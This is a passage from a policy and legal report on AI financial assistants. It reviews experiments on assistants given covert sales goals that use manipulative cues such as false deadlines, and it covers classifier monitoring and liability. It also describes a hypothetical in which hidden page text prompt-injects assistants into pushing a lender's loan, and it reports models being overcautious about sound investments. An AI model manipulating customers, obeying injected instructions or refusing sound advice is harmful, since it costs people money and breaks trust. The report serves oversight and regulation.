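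These effects are large, but they don't measure harm. The model argued for the steadier fund with some people and the riskier one with others, so a switch could leave someone better or worse off. The experiment also compared the model with one-sided cards instead of a neutral assistant. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that conversation may have helped people engage with the details, and they call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it includes honest persuasion. A deployer repeating the experiment for INVESTMENT should add a group that talks to a neutral assistant and ask everyone afterwards what the fund charges.

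Results in India differed from those in the UK and the US on most of the finance outcomes, so a firm that tests its assistant in London cannot assume it will get the same results in Mumbai.

### Why more cues did not mean more influence

Manipulative cues appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies under explicit steering, compared with 8.8% when it had only a covert goal. Both figures come from the policy task. Akbulut and colleagues had checked their judge only on policy conversations, so nobody knows the rates in finance.

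In the policy task, using more than three times as many cues made no significant difference to what people believed or did. In the finance task, explicit steering had a significantly larger effect than the covert goal only in the first row of the table.

Part of the explanation may be that some cues backfire. In the policy conversations, people were less likely to move towards the model's position when it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it had disparaged a group or cast doubt on other sources. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not adjust them for the number of comparisons. The model may have appealed to fear because the person was already resisting.

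The list of cues is also incomplete. A model with a covert goal can describe one fund's strengths and leave out the other's, and none of the eight cues covers that.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) found that scores from four existing automated methods for assessing manipulation or persuasion did not track how far people's beliefs moved. They had 1,035 people talk to GPT-4o about everyday questions, including whether to start investing. In some conversations the model had a hidden incentive, such as encouraging people to spend more. Language models that tried to predict the belief change directly did better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, but that still leaves at least three-quarters of the variation unexplained. Shen and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Sabour and others on financial and emotional decisions, in which a hidden incentive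 alone pushed people towards harmful options almost as effectively as explicit psychological tactics did.

### Evidence for conduct tests and harm tests

Manipulative cues are only weakly linked to effects on users, which matters legally because some laws prohibit the conduct itself while others require harm. Under the UK's 2024 Act, one transcript containing a false deadline could be enough to establish a violation, and the deployer could not defend itself with an experiment showing that customers ignored the deadline. An experiment is more useful in a US deception case, because it can show that the deadline was likely to affect people's choices.

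To show the harm that the US unfairness test and the EU's AI Act require, an enforcer needs evidence of what customers bought and what it cost them. An assistant with cues in 9% of its replies could cause larger losses than one with cues in 30% if it is better at steering people to expensive products. A regulator that used cue rates to measure harm could therefore pursue the wrong firm.

Deployers should therefore report the two results separately rather than combine them into a single manipulation score. Training an assistant to stop mentioning poverty in old age will lower its cue rate, but if it still has a covert goal, customers may buy the expensive fund about as often as before, so removing the goal is likely to achieve more.

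### Models that kept warning about fraud

*Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) also provides reassuring evidence on whether models drop their warnings when a customer is already excited about a fraudulent investment. The experiment used seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and twelve investments ranging from index funds to obvious frauds. Each model discussed each investment 40 times, half with a neutral opening and half with an enthusiastic one, for a total of 3,360 conversations. The customer then pushed back against any warning. A group of 1,201 US adults played the adviser in the same scenarios.

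Enthusiasm made the warnings very slightly stronger, although Powdthavee had predicted that it would weaken them. No model endorsed a fraud in its first reply, whereas 13 to 14% of the human advisers did. Under pressure, the models switched from declining to endorse an investment to endorsing it in only 9 of 3,350 observations. Depending on the type of fraud, 16% to 26% of the humans stopped warning about it, compared with at most 8% of the models.

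Some models did worse than others. GPT-4o mini's warnings fell by more than two points on a five-point scale after one round of pressure. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave much weaker warnings than the others about legal but risky products. The models were also sometimes too cautious. They endorsed sound investments such as an index fund 44% of the time, compared with 78% for the humans. An assistant willing to recommend an index fund would have served the customer in INVESTMENT well.

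This is good evidence that models don't simply tell customers what they want to hear about money. It is much weaker evidence about manipulation by a deployer, because nobody instructed the models to sell the fraud. In the main experiment, they had no hidden instructions and nothing to sell. In a follow-up test, an instruction to maximise user satisfaction made the warnings milder, but every reply still contained one.

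The scenarios were also unusually clear. Some funds promised 40% a year with no volatility, which any model can recognise as impossible, while a legal fund with a 1.5% charge has no such obvious warning sign. The human advisers were members of the public, so the experiment does not show that models outperform professionals. A language model scored the replies, and Powdthavee planned to check its scoring against human reviewers beforehand but did not. A second model later rescored 250 replies and agreed with the first in every case on whether the reply contained a warning.

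### How regulators have tested trading apps

Financial regulators have used randomised experiments to measure how software influences investors. In *Digital engagement practices*, a research note for the FCA, Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues (2024) gave 9,140 people a simulated trading app and 50p of real money. Participants divided the money among nine investments and could then trade for five minutes. Each of these trades cost 2% of its value and prices moved unpredictably, so the best strategy was to stop trading and earn money from a typing task.

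Some participants saw a plain version of the app and made 13.6 trades on average. Others saw a version with one of four added features. Push notifications increased the average by 11%, and points that counted towards a prize draw increased it by 12%. Flashing prices and a leaderboard of top traders had no significant effect on the number of trades.

In this experiment, none of the features led to a riskier final portfolio or significantly changed what people earned from trading. A regulator looking only at investment results would have concluded that the notifications were harmless. But people with any of the four features completed fewer typing tasks, so they earned less from those tasks. The averages also hid the fact that flashing prices and the leaderboard increased trading more among people with low financial literacy than among those with high literacy.

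The Ontario Securities Commission (OSC), a Canadian regulator, has run two similar trials. In the first, people who earned points for trading made 39% more trades, though the points were worth almost nothing. The second, *Gamification Revisited*, had 3,509 Canadian participants. A feed of other users' posts increased the share of trading in the stocks it promoted by 12%, and a button for copying a successful trader increased it by 18%. A leaderboard reduced the number of trades by 14%, though the researchers had expected it to increase trading.

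Experts could not predict even the direction of the leaderboard's effect, which is a good reason to run such trials. OSC recommends that firms run their own A/B tests and that regulators collect data from them. A regulator could also test an AI assistant by randomly assigning volunteers to a neutral version or the deployer's version and comparing which fund they choose. It would need to repeat the trial when the deployer changes the model. Repeating trials was less urgent for trading apps with fixed features.

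### Watching logs, sales and complaints

After launch, firms can study real customers instead of volunteers. The Consumer Duty already requires UK firms to monitor customer outcomes, and an assistant provides unusually detailed data for doing so.

The deployer can compare the assistant's logs with sales records to see what customers did after receiving advice. For INVESTMENT, it could track what share of customers choose the 1.5% fund when the 0.2% fund is on the same platform. If that share rises from 20% to 35% in the week after a model update, someone should read the transcripts. The rise alone would not prove manipulation, because an advertising campaign might have brought in different customers. Releasing the update to a random half of customers first would show whether the update itself changes their choices, but a firm should do this only after the update has passed its earlier tests.

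The FCA's *Playing the market* uses real customers' trading records from several platforms to study the same kinds of app features. According to Finance Magnates' *FCA’s Review Exposes Concerns over Push Notifications and Prize Draws*, apps with more of these features tend to attract younger, lower-income users, who trade more and often get poorer returns. Trading records can reveal such patterns, but they cannot show how much the features themselves contributed, because the apps attract different people in the first place.

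Complaints are the weakest of the three sources, because customers have to notice a problem before they can report it. Of the 34 people Shi and colleagues interviewed, 31 recognised brand favouritism as manipulative, but only 17 recognised excessive flattery. Customers would probably recognise both less often in ordinary use. The participants were aged 18 to 29 and used chatbots regularly. Unlike ordinary customers, they also saw a neutral reply beside the manipulative one, and an interviewer asked them whether anything felt manipulative.

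Satisfaction scores are also a poor way to detect manipulation. In the finance task, Akbulut and colleagues asked people whether the chatbot's main priority had been to help them make the best decision for themselves. Its priority was in fact to promote a fund, yet the average rating on a five-point scale was 3.82 under explicit steering and 3.80 when the chatbot had only a covert goal.

### What a classifier's flags mean

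A deployer with many customers will probably use a classifier, a program that flags suspicious conversations for people to read. Suppose 2% of 10,000 conversations are manipulative, and the classifier catches 85% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| Not manipulative | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| **Total** | **660** | **9,340** | **10,000** |

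Only 170 of the 660 flags are correct, or about 26%. The classifier is reasonably accurate, but honest conversations are so much more common that a small error rate produces most of the flags. If the deployer improves its assistant until only 0.2% of conversations are manipulative, the same classifier will flag 516 conversations, 17 of them correctly. About 97% of the reviewers' work will then be false alarms, and they may stop reading carefully when the remaining cases are hardest to find.

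Regulators and deployers should therefore treat a flag as a reason to read the conversation, not as a finding. In the first example, a headline such as "6.6% of conversations flagged" would give a figure more than three times the true rate. The deployer can correct for the errors only if it knows the error rates precisely. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the 660 flags imply that 2% of conversations are manipulative. That estimate falls to about 0.8% if the false-alarm rate is 6%, and rises to about 3.2% if it is 4%.

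### Human review, records and privacy

Reading the 660 flagged conversations takes 55 hours at five minutes each. A bank can manage that, but it won't find the 30 manipulative conversations that the classifier missed. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the 9,340 unflagged conversations. A sample of 300 has a 38% chance of including none of the 30, so finding none would offer little reassurance. Reviewers would do better to oversample the conversations where manipulation would do the most harm, such as those with customers who need money soon or who bought the most expensive product.

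Two reviewers should read the difficult cases independently, without knowing whether the classifier flagged them. The deployer can then use their decisions to improve the classifier. The deployer also has to contact the customers in the 170 confirmed cases, since it would be hard to defend leaving a customer in the fund after finding that they were given a false deadline.

Reviewers need more than the transcript of each LOAN conversation. The deployer should also store which loans the assistant had access to, who was paying the deployer that day, and the versions of the model and its instructions, so that a tester can rerun the conversation with one fact changed. It should keep conversations that ended without a sale too, because they include those of customers who recognised the pressure and left.

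Monitoring an assistant creates a large store of sensitive information. People tell an assistant about debts, illness and divorce, and many would not expect an employee to read those conversations. UK and EU data protection law requires firms to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. A deployer could delete most unflagged conversations after a set period, keep a random sample for longer, and retain confirmed cases of manipulation until any dispute is over.

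Removing names and account numbers before review helps, but reviewers still need to see the customer's circumstances. A reviewer who cannot see that the customer is 62, frightened and in need of 20,000 cannot tell that anything is wrong with INVESTMENT. Those details would also be useful to a sales team, because they show which fears preceded a purchase, so the deployer should keep the review data away from anyone who trains the assistant to sell.

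## Deciding who is liable

Once reviewers confirm that an assistant has manipulated a customer, somebody has to compensate that customer. Nobody can sue or prosecute the assistant because, as Mills notes, AI systems have no legal personality in the UK. Up to five others may be responsible: the regulated firm, the senior manager in charge, the operator of an unauthorised app, the model developer and an advertiser that paid for influence. Each is subject to different laws, some of which require proof of intent and many of which only a regulator can enforce.

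### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot is about an airline ticket. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the opposite policy. Air Canada refused the refund.

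In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated misleading information from the airline's chatbot as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that Air Canada made it carelessly, that he reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's own website. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. It awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars, plus interest and fees.

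The reasoning applies to parts of both conversations. The false deadline and the statement that 29% is the best rate available are both untrue, and both appear on the deployer's own service. Silence about the index fund is harder to fit, because this kind of legal claim requires a misleading statement.

*Moffatt* is a weak precedent, however. The tribunal hears small claims in British Columbia and is not a court (Business Law Today). In a message to other legal scholars, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. Air Canada made the case easier to decide by never explaining how its chatbot worked or producing the contract terms it relied on. No outside developer was involved. Sookman (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools, which seems about right.

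Air Canada offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so the tribunal assumed that any such evidence would not have helped the airline. If a deployer has deleted its logs, a court could similarly assume that the missing transcript would not have helped the deployer.

### The regulated firm in the UK

Under the FCA's outsourcing rules, a UK firm remains fully responsible for important functions that it outsources. Herrington Carmichael's *FCA Approach to AI* advises firms that rely on third-party AI services to comply with these rules. According to Albu, the FCA confirmed in its November 2026 statement on AI agents that responsibility stays with the firm whether it built the system or bought it.

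The FCA, which spoke to around 140 firms during 2025, acknowledged that it is a "challenge" for firms to judge whether a supplier's AI fits their own approach to risk (MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026)). The law firm Ropes & Gray reports that some firms have held back from using third-party tools that make decisions affecting customers because they are unsure who is accountable.

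Customers can sue under section 138D of the Financial Services and Markets Act for losses caused by a breach of FCA rules, and they do not have to prove intent. This right covers the suitability rules and most consumer credit rules, but the FCA excluded the Consumer Duty, which is the rule that covers manipulation most directly.

The false deadline is the most obvious wrong in INVESTMENT, but it could be harder to sue over than the unsuitable recommendation. This is because a firm that took reasonable steps to keep its investment communications fair, clear and not misleading has a defence to a section 138D claim under the rule requiring this. The Misrepresentation Act 1967 may fill this gap if the customer's contract is with the deployer. Under that Act, a party that induces a contract with a false statement must pay damages unless it proves that it reasonably believed the statement. A deployer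 could hardly prove that it believed in a deadline its assistant had invented.

For most people the Financial Ombudsman Service is a better route than court. It is free to customers, which matters because individual losses are often small. After one year, the extra charge has cost the customer in INVESTMENT about 780, which is too little to justify hiring a lawyer. If the customer accepts the Ombudsman's final decision, the firm must comply. The Ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable, taking into account the FCA's rules, including the Duty, so it can award compensation where a court could not.

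### Senior managers

Under the Senior Managers Regime, UK firms must give named individuals responsibility for particular areas of the business. If a firm breaks a rule, the FCA can discipline the manager responsible for that area if it shows that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. The regime does not give customers a right to sue the manager for this failure.

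A 2023 case suggests what those steps include. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new IT system built by a sister company. The system failed and locked many of them out of their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to check that the supplier was ready. A manager who relies on a model developer's assurances without testing them would be taking a similar risk.

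David Geale of the FCA told Parliament's Treasury Committee that individuals are "on the hook" for harm that AI causes consumers (Aveni, *AI agents and the SMCR*, 2026). It is less clear what they must do to avoid blame. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the Senior Managers and Certification Regime prescribes no senior manager responsibility for AI, so firms have to decide who holds it. Lawyers were already asking the FCA to fill the gaps in January (Davidson, *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers*, 2026). The FCA published examples of good and poor practice in October, but the lawyer David Rundle thinks they shed little light on what it expects (Investment Week, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026).

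Mills thinks the regime works well while AI only recommends, as it does in both conversations. It becomes harder to apply when AI prepares transactions for a person to approve. When AI acts by itself, a manager could struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control. The manager would still be accountable, but neither the manager nor the FCA could easily work out which decision had caused the harm. Mills suggests that better tools for testing AI before and after launch could help managers show that they took reasonable steps.

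The review also makes a good argument for keeping the regime. A firm racing to adopt AI might treat fines as a cost of growth, but an executive whose own career is at risk is less likely to do so.

### Firms and their customers in the US

US regulators can also act without proving that a firm meant to mislead anyone. In *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963), an adviser bought shares, recommended them in its newsletter, and sold them when the price rose. The Supreme Court held that the SEC did not have to prove that the adviser intended to injure its clients.

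In *Robare v. SEC* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld a finding that an investment adviser had been negligent under section 206(2) of the Advisers Act. The Robare Group received payments from Fidelity, a large investment company, when clients invested in certain funds, and did not disclose the arrangement properly. The court rejected a second finding, that the firm had "willfully" left the information out of its SEC filings, because a careless omission is not a wilful one. An adviser that failed to notice its AI assistant increasingly recommending the fund most profitable for the firm could likewise be negligent without having acted wilfully.

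A broker that sells funds through an assistant must also supervise those sales. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires brokers to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance, and their written procedures must cover the types of business they do. Another part of the rule concerns "associated persons", roughly the people working for the broker, which do not include an assistant.

Customers can bring far fewer claims under federal law than regulators can. They cannot sue under the UDAAP ban, section 5 of the FTC Act or Regulation Best Interest. In *Transamerica v. Lewis* (1979), the Supreme Court let advisory clients cancel an unlawful contract and recover what they had paid under it, but not claim damages for their investment losses. Customers can claim damages under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, but only if they prove intent or recklessness, which is hard when no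 human wrote the statement.

State law is more useful. Brokers' customers usually take their claims to FINRA arbitration, where they can argue negligence or misrepresentation under state law. Borrowers can use state consumer protection laws, which vary. In New York, the customer in LOAN could sue over deception but not under the new bans on unfair and abusive conduct. Massachusetts also lets consumers sue over unfair practices, and a court there must double or triple the damages if the violation was wilful or knowing. A customer who lost $1,670 could then win up to about $5,000, plus legal fees.

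### App operators and advertisers

An app operator that deals directly with customers is in much the same position as a regulated firm, except that in the UK it may be breaking the law just by operating. If it advises on investments without the authorisation it needs, its users can recover what they paid for the advice. They may also be able to cancel the investment, because section 27 of the 2000 Act can make an authorised firm's contract unenforceable if the customer entered into it because of an unauthorised business's unlawful advice. In *Adams v Options* (2021), the Court of Appeal let a customer recover his money from an authorised pension provider because an unauthorised introducer had persuaded him to transfer his pension.

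This remedy can be hard on the authorised firm, which may not have known that the other business was acting unlawfully. A court can uphold the contract if that would be just and equitable, and it must consider whether the firm knew. A fund company that has never heard of the app would have a much better defence than one that pays the app to send it customers.

In the US, the UDAAP ban applies directly to both the operator of the loan comparison app and the partner lender. The lender is responsible for its own misleading claims. To hold it liable for the app's steering as well, an enforcer would normally have to show that the lender "knowingly or recklessly" gave the operator substantial assistance. Paying an ordinary commission probably isn't enough, but paying a higher one after learning that the app hides cheaper loans could be.

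UK law on financial promotions treats advertisers as communicating a message if they cause someone else to communicate it, so an investment company cannot avoid the rules by having an AI assistant deliver its pitch.

### Reaching the model developer

Dodd-Frank can apply in two ways to the developer of a model that another company deploys. One is through the UDAAP ban, which also covers a "service provider", a business that provides a material service to a covered person in connection with a consumer financial product. This includes businesses that help to design or operate the product, but not those that only supply support services "of a type provided to businesses generally". Whether the developer is a service provider depends on what it did for the loan app.

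| What the developer did | Probable position under Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|
| Sold access to a general model on standard terms | Outside, as a general support service |
| Trained a version for the app, rewarding completed loans | Service provider, since it helped to design the product |
| Learned that the app was hiding cheaper loans and kept helping it | Liable for substantial assistance if the help was significant |

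As a service provider, the developer would be liable for its own unfair, deceptive or abusive conduct, whether or not it intended any harm. It would be liable for substantial assistance only if it acted knowingly or recklessly. This gives developers an unfortunate incentive not to read their business customers' instructions, so that they can say they did not know about the steering. A developer that reads the instructions may discover the steering and become liable if it does nothing.

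In March 2026, a federal judge in California did not accept a similar excuse in *Bouck v. Meta*. Investors had lost money after seeing scam advertisements for Chinese penny stocks on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta argued that software, not people, had reviewed the ads. The judge replied that Meta could not plead ignorance just because it had "tasked some software program with doing the first pass". Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, finds this too superficial. It is hard to say when a machine "knows" something, and companies now automate much of their screening for good reasons.

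UK law is less helpful to someone suing a developer. The customer usually has no contract with the developer, and a negligence claim for purely financial loss normally requires the developer to have accepted responsibility towards that customer, so a developer whose name never appears on the screen has a strong defence. The Treasury can bring critical suppliers under the financial regulators' oversight, but according to Addleshaw Goddard it has not yet designated any. Mills describes that regime as restricted to systemic issues, and it would not compensate a customer.

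Product liability law generally does not help customers who have only lost money. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people do not have to prove fault, but the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, and excludes purely financial loss. A customer who developed a recognised psychiatric illness because an assistant frightened them might have a claim for the illness, but not for the fund's charges. US product liability law generally has the same limit. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, and Google, but that case concerned a teenager's death.

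### Does Section 230 protect AI answers?

Section 230, a US law from 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, so a customer generally can't sue Facebook over a stranger's bad investment tip. An assistant's answer is different because the model composes it. Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, thinks a company that helps create content is not immune, according to the magazine Reason.

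*Bouck* is the ruling closest to financial advice. Meta offered advertisers an AI tool that could expand a simple promise of high returns into finished ads with new text and images. The judge held that Section 230 did not protect Meta from the claim that this tool had generated some of the false statements. On the same day he dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which scammers had used the plaintiffs' likenesses in ads that falsely showed them endorsing investments. He dismissed it because the plaintiffs claimed only that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads, not that Meta had helped to write them.

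The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter call the *Bouck* ruling unprecedented because no court in that federal circuit had previously allowed such a claim over ads that a third party made with a platform's AI tool. Trial courts have varied, though, and Crowell & Moring cite a 2024 decision that a platform kept its Section 230 protection when it used generative AI to moderate posts. A financial assistant differs from that platform because it writes its own text rather than moderating other people's. Character.AI did not raise Section 230 in its defence, which a commentator quoted by Fortune (2025) took as a sign that chatbot companies doubt it would work. No ruling has settled whether Section 230 applies to AI, but courts have become more reluctant to apply it, at least early in a case (Munger, Tolles & Olson, *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230*, 2026).

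The investors in *Bouck* overcame Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped create the false statements, but in June the same judge dismissed the case because that argument brought it under a 1998 law. The law bars most class actions brought under state law over false statements connected with buying nationally traded securities. Another judge followed this reasoning in two similar cases in July.

Customers who bought the share fund in INVESTMENT could face the same problem if they sued as a group. An individual customer could still use state law. The borrowers in LOAN could also use it, because an ordinary consumer loan is not a security.

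### Responsibility along the chain

| Who | Main legal route | State of mind | Who can bring the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UK regulated firm** | FCA rules; misrepresentation | No intent needed; reasonable steps or a reasonable belief can be a defence | Customer, except that only the FCA can enforce the Consumer Duty directly; the Ombudsman can consider it |
| **UK senior manager** | Duty to take reasonable steps | Carelessness | Regulators |
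| **US broker or adviser** | Regulation Best Interest; FINRA supervision; Advisers Act | Carelessness; intent or recklessness for the most serious charges | SEC and FINRA; customers mainly through state law |
| **App operator** | UK rules on unauthorised business; US UDAAP ban and state consumer law | Usually none | Regulators; customers in some cases |
| **Model developer** | UDAAP ban as a service provider; substantial assistance | None for its own unlawful conduct; knowledge or recklessness for assistance | CFPB and states |
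| **Paying advertiser** | Promotion rules; UDAAP ban; misrepresentation | None for its own misleading claims; knowledge or recklessness for assistance | Regulators; customers if they bought from the advertiser |

### Four versions of the two conversations

**The deployer ordered the steering.** Here the deployer instructed the assistant to promote its own fund or the partner's loan and to use pressure. This is the easiest version to prove, because the instructions show intent. The customer in INVESTMENT can add a federal fraud claim in the US, and the customer in LOAN may get multiple damages in a state like Massachusetts. A UK senior manager who approved the instructions could hardly claim to have taken reasonable steps. The developer is probably not liable unless it helped write the instructions or knew about them.

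**The model learned it from sales targets.** The deployer trained the assistant on completed sales and never checked how it made them, but nobody asked for false deadlines. The UK suitability claim is as strong as before because it doesn't require intent. In the US, regulators can still rely on negligence. The customer's federal fraud claim is much weaker, although it could become stronger if the deployer saw sales of its expensive fund jump and chose not to look at the transcripts. In the loan case, a developer that did this training for the deployer is probably a service provider.

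Suppose next that an advertiser caused the steering. The partner lender adds text to its product page, invisible to human readers, that instructs any AI assistant to recommend its loan and ignore the others. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In INVESTMENT, an outside company would do the same to promote its own fund. The advertiser is the most at fault, and it may be liable for fraud if it intended the deception.

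The deployer may still be liable. Prompt injection is a well-known weakness, so a UK regulator would call the harm foreseeable and ask what the deployer did to block it. In the US, the deployer might argue that Section 230 protects it because the advertiser supplied the information. That defence would be fairly strong if the assistant only displayed the advertiser's text, as in *Suddeth*, but much weaker if the assistant turned the hidden instruction into its own sales pitch, as in *Bouck*.

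**A general-purpose assistant gives manipulative advice without being instructed to.** No seller pays for the advice, and nobody designed the assistant for finance. It invents a deadline for a fund it found online, or recommends a loan at 29% and overlooks one at 14%. The developer is also the deployer, so no other company behind the assistant is to blame.

In the UK, the customer cannot go to the Ombudsman if the FCA is right that these assistants are outside the regulatory perimeter. If Fatchett is right that they give regulated advice, section 27 might let the customer recover the investment from the fund company. That would be an odd result, since the company did nothing wrong. Its ignorance would also count in its favour. A paying subscriber could also argue that the developer did not provide its service with reasonable care and skill, but UK courts have not yet applied that duty to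 an assistant's financial advice.

In the US, the customer could claim negligent misrepresentation, and the developer would point to its warnings that the assistant can be wrong. In 2025 a Georgia court relied partly on such warnings when it ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case brought by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. However, the journalist who received that answer had not believed it, whereas a customer who moves 60,000 has clearly believed the advice.

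| Version | Most likely to be liable | Main difficulty for the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer ordered it | Deployer | Getting the instructions |
| Model learned it | Deployer; developer too if it did the training | Proving intent, where a claim needs it |
| Advertiser planted it | Advertiser, then deployer | Tracing the hidden text |
| General-purpose assistant, unprompted | Perhaps the developer | Finding any duty the developer owed |

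### Customers with no realistic claim

Someone who recognised the false deadline and closed the app has nothing to recover, because almost every private claim requires a loss. Customers who took the partner's loan at 15% when they could have had one at 14% lost about 105 each. A UK customer could complain to the Ombudsman about this loss if the app were authorised. An American would have to find out about the steering, identify a suitable state law and decide whether 105 was worth pursuing. Many consumer contracts also ban class actions, so the 4,000 borrowers might not be able to combine their claims.

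A person who acted on an honest mistake by a free general-purpose assistant has the weakest position. In the UK, they cannot take a complaint to the Ombudsman and probably cannot sue under FCA rules. Product liability law excludes the loss, and consumers' private right to redress for misleading or aggressive practices largely excludes financial services. According to Business Quarter, the FCA's guidance encourages people to check what protection they would have if an AI-assisted transaction went wrong, but in Yonder's survey most people who used AI for their finances did not know.

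In the US, too, customers often have no private claim if a lender's assistant wins their trust and exploits it without saying anything misleading. Only the CFPB or a state may be able to act, and the CFPB is bringing very few cases.

### Should the deployer or the developer pay?

There are strong reasons to start with the deployer when assigning liability. It chooses the products, writes the assistant's instructions and earns the money. It also holds the transcripts and knows who the customers are. For example, it knows when its assistant is selling funds to people in their sixties, which the developer may not. Customers also know to complain to the deployer. If they had to work out whether a false deadline came from the deployer's instructions or the developer's training data, few would succeed, because both companies keep that evidence to themselves.

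In theory, the deployer can then recover its costs from a developer that was at fault, but this depends on their contract. Software suppliers often cap their liability at about a year's fees. Suppose the company behind the loan app pays 50,000 a year for its model and owes 4,000 customers 1,670 each, or about 6.7 million. Under such a cap, it would recover less than 1% of that from the developer. A large bank might negotiate better terms, but a small app company could not.

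That is one reason to reach developers directly. Another is that a developer can sometimes prevent the harm much more cheaply than the firms using its model. If 50 firms use a model that tends to invent deadlines, and each spends 100,000 on finding and blocking the problem, they spend 5 million in total. The developer might fix it once for 500,000. Many of the firms would also miss the problem, because firms have trouble assessing suppliers' AI, as the FCA accepts.

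Developers can fairly reply that they can't foresee every product a deployer will sell, and that a general model that is good at persuasion is useful to charities and teachers as well as lenders. A developer that had to compensate every customer who received bad advice might stop its models from discussing money at all, which would most hurt people who can't afford an adviser.

The deployer should probably answer to the customer in every case, and the developer should share liability only if it trained the model to sell for a particular deployer, or knew of a specific manipulative habit and did not warn the firms using the model. Dodd-Frank's two routes already come close to this, although a developer that deliberately avoided finding out should also count as having known. A company that offers its own assistant to the public should count as a deployer, whatever it calls itself. That would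 cover the general-purpose assistants, whose users currently have the fewest ways to get their money back.

Some customers of small apps would still go unpaid. The UK compensation scheme can compensate customers when an authorised firm fails, but not when an unauthorised start-up does. If the loan app in this example collapsed owing 6.7 million, its customers could win in court and recover nothing, unless the law also gave them a claim against the lender or the developer.
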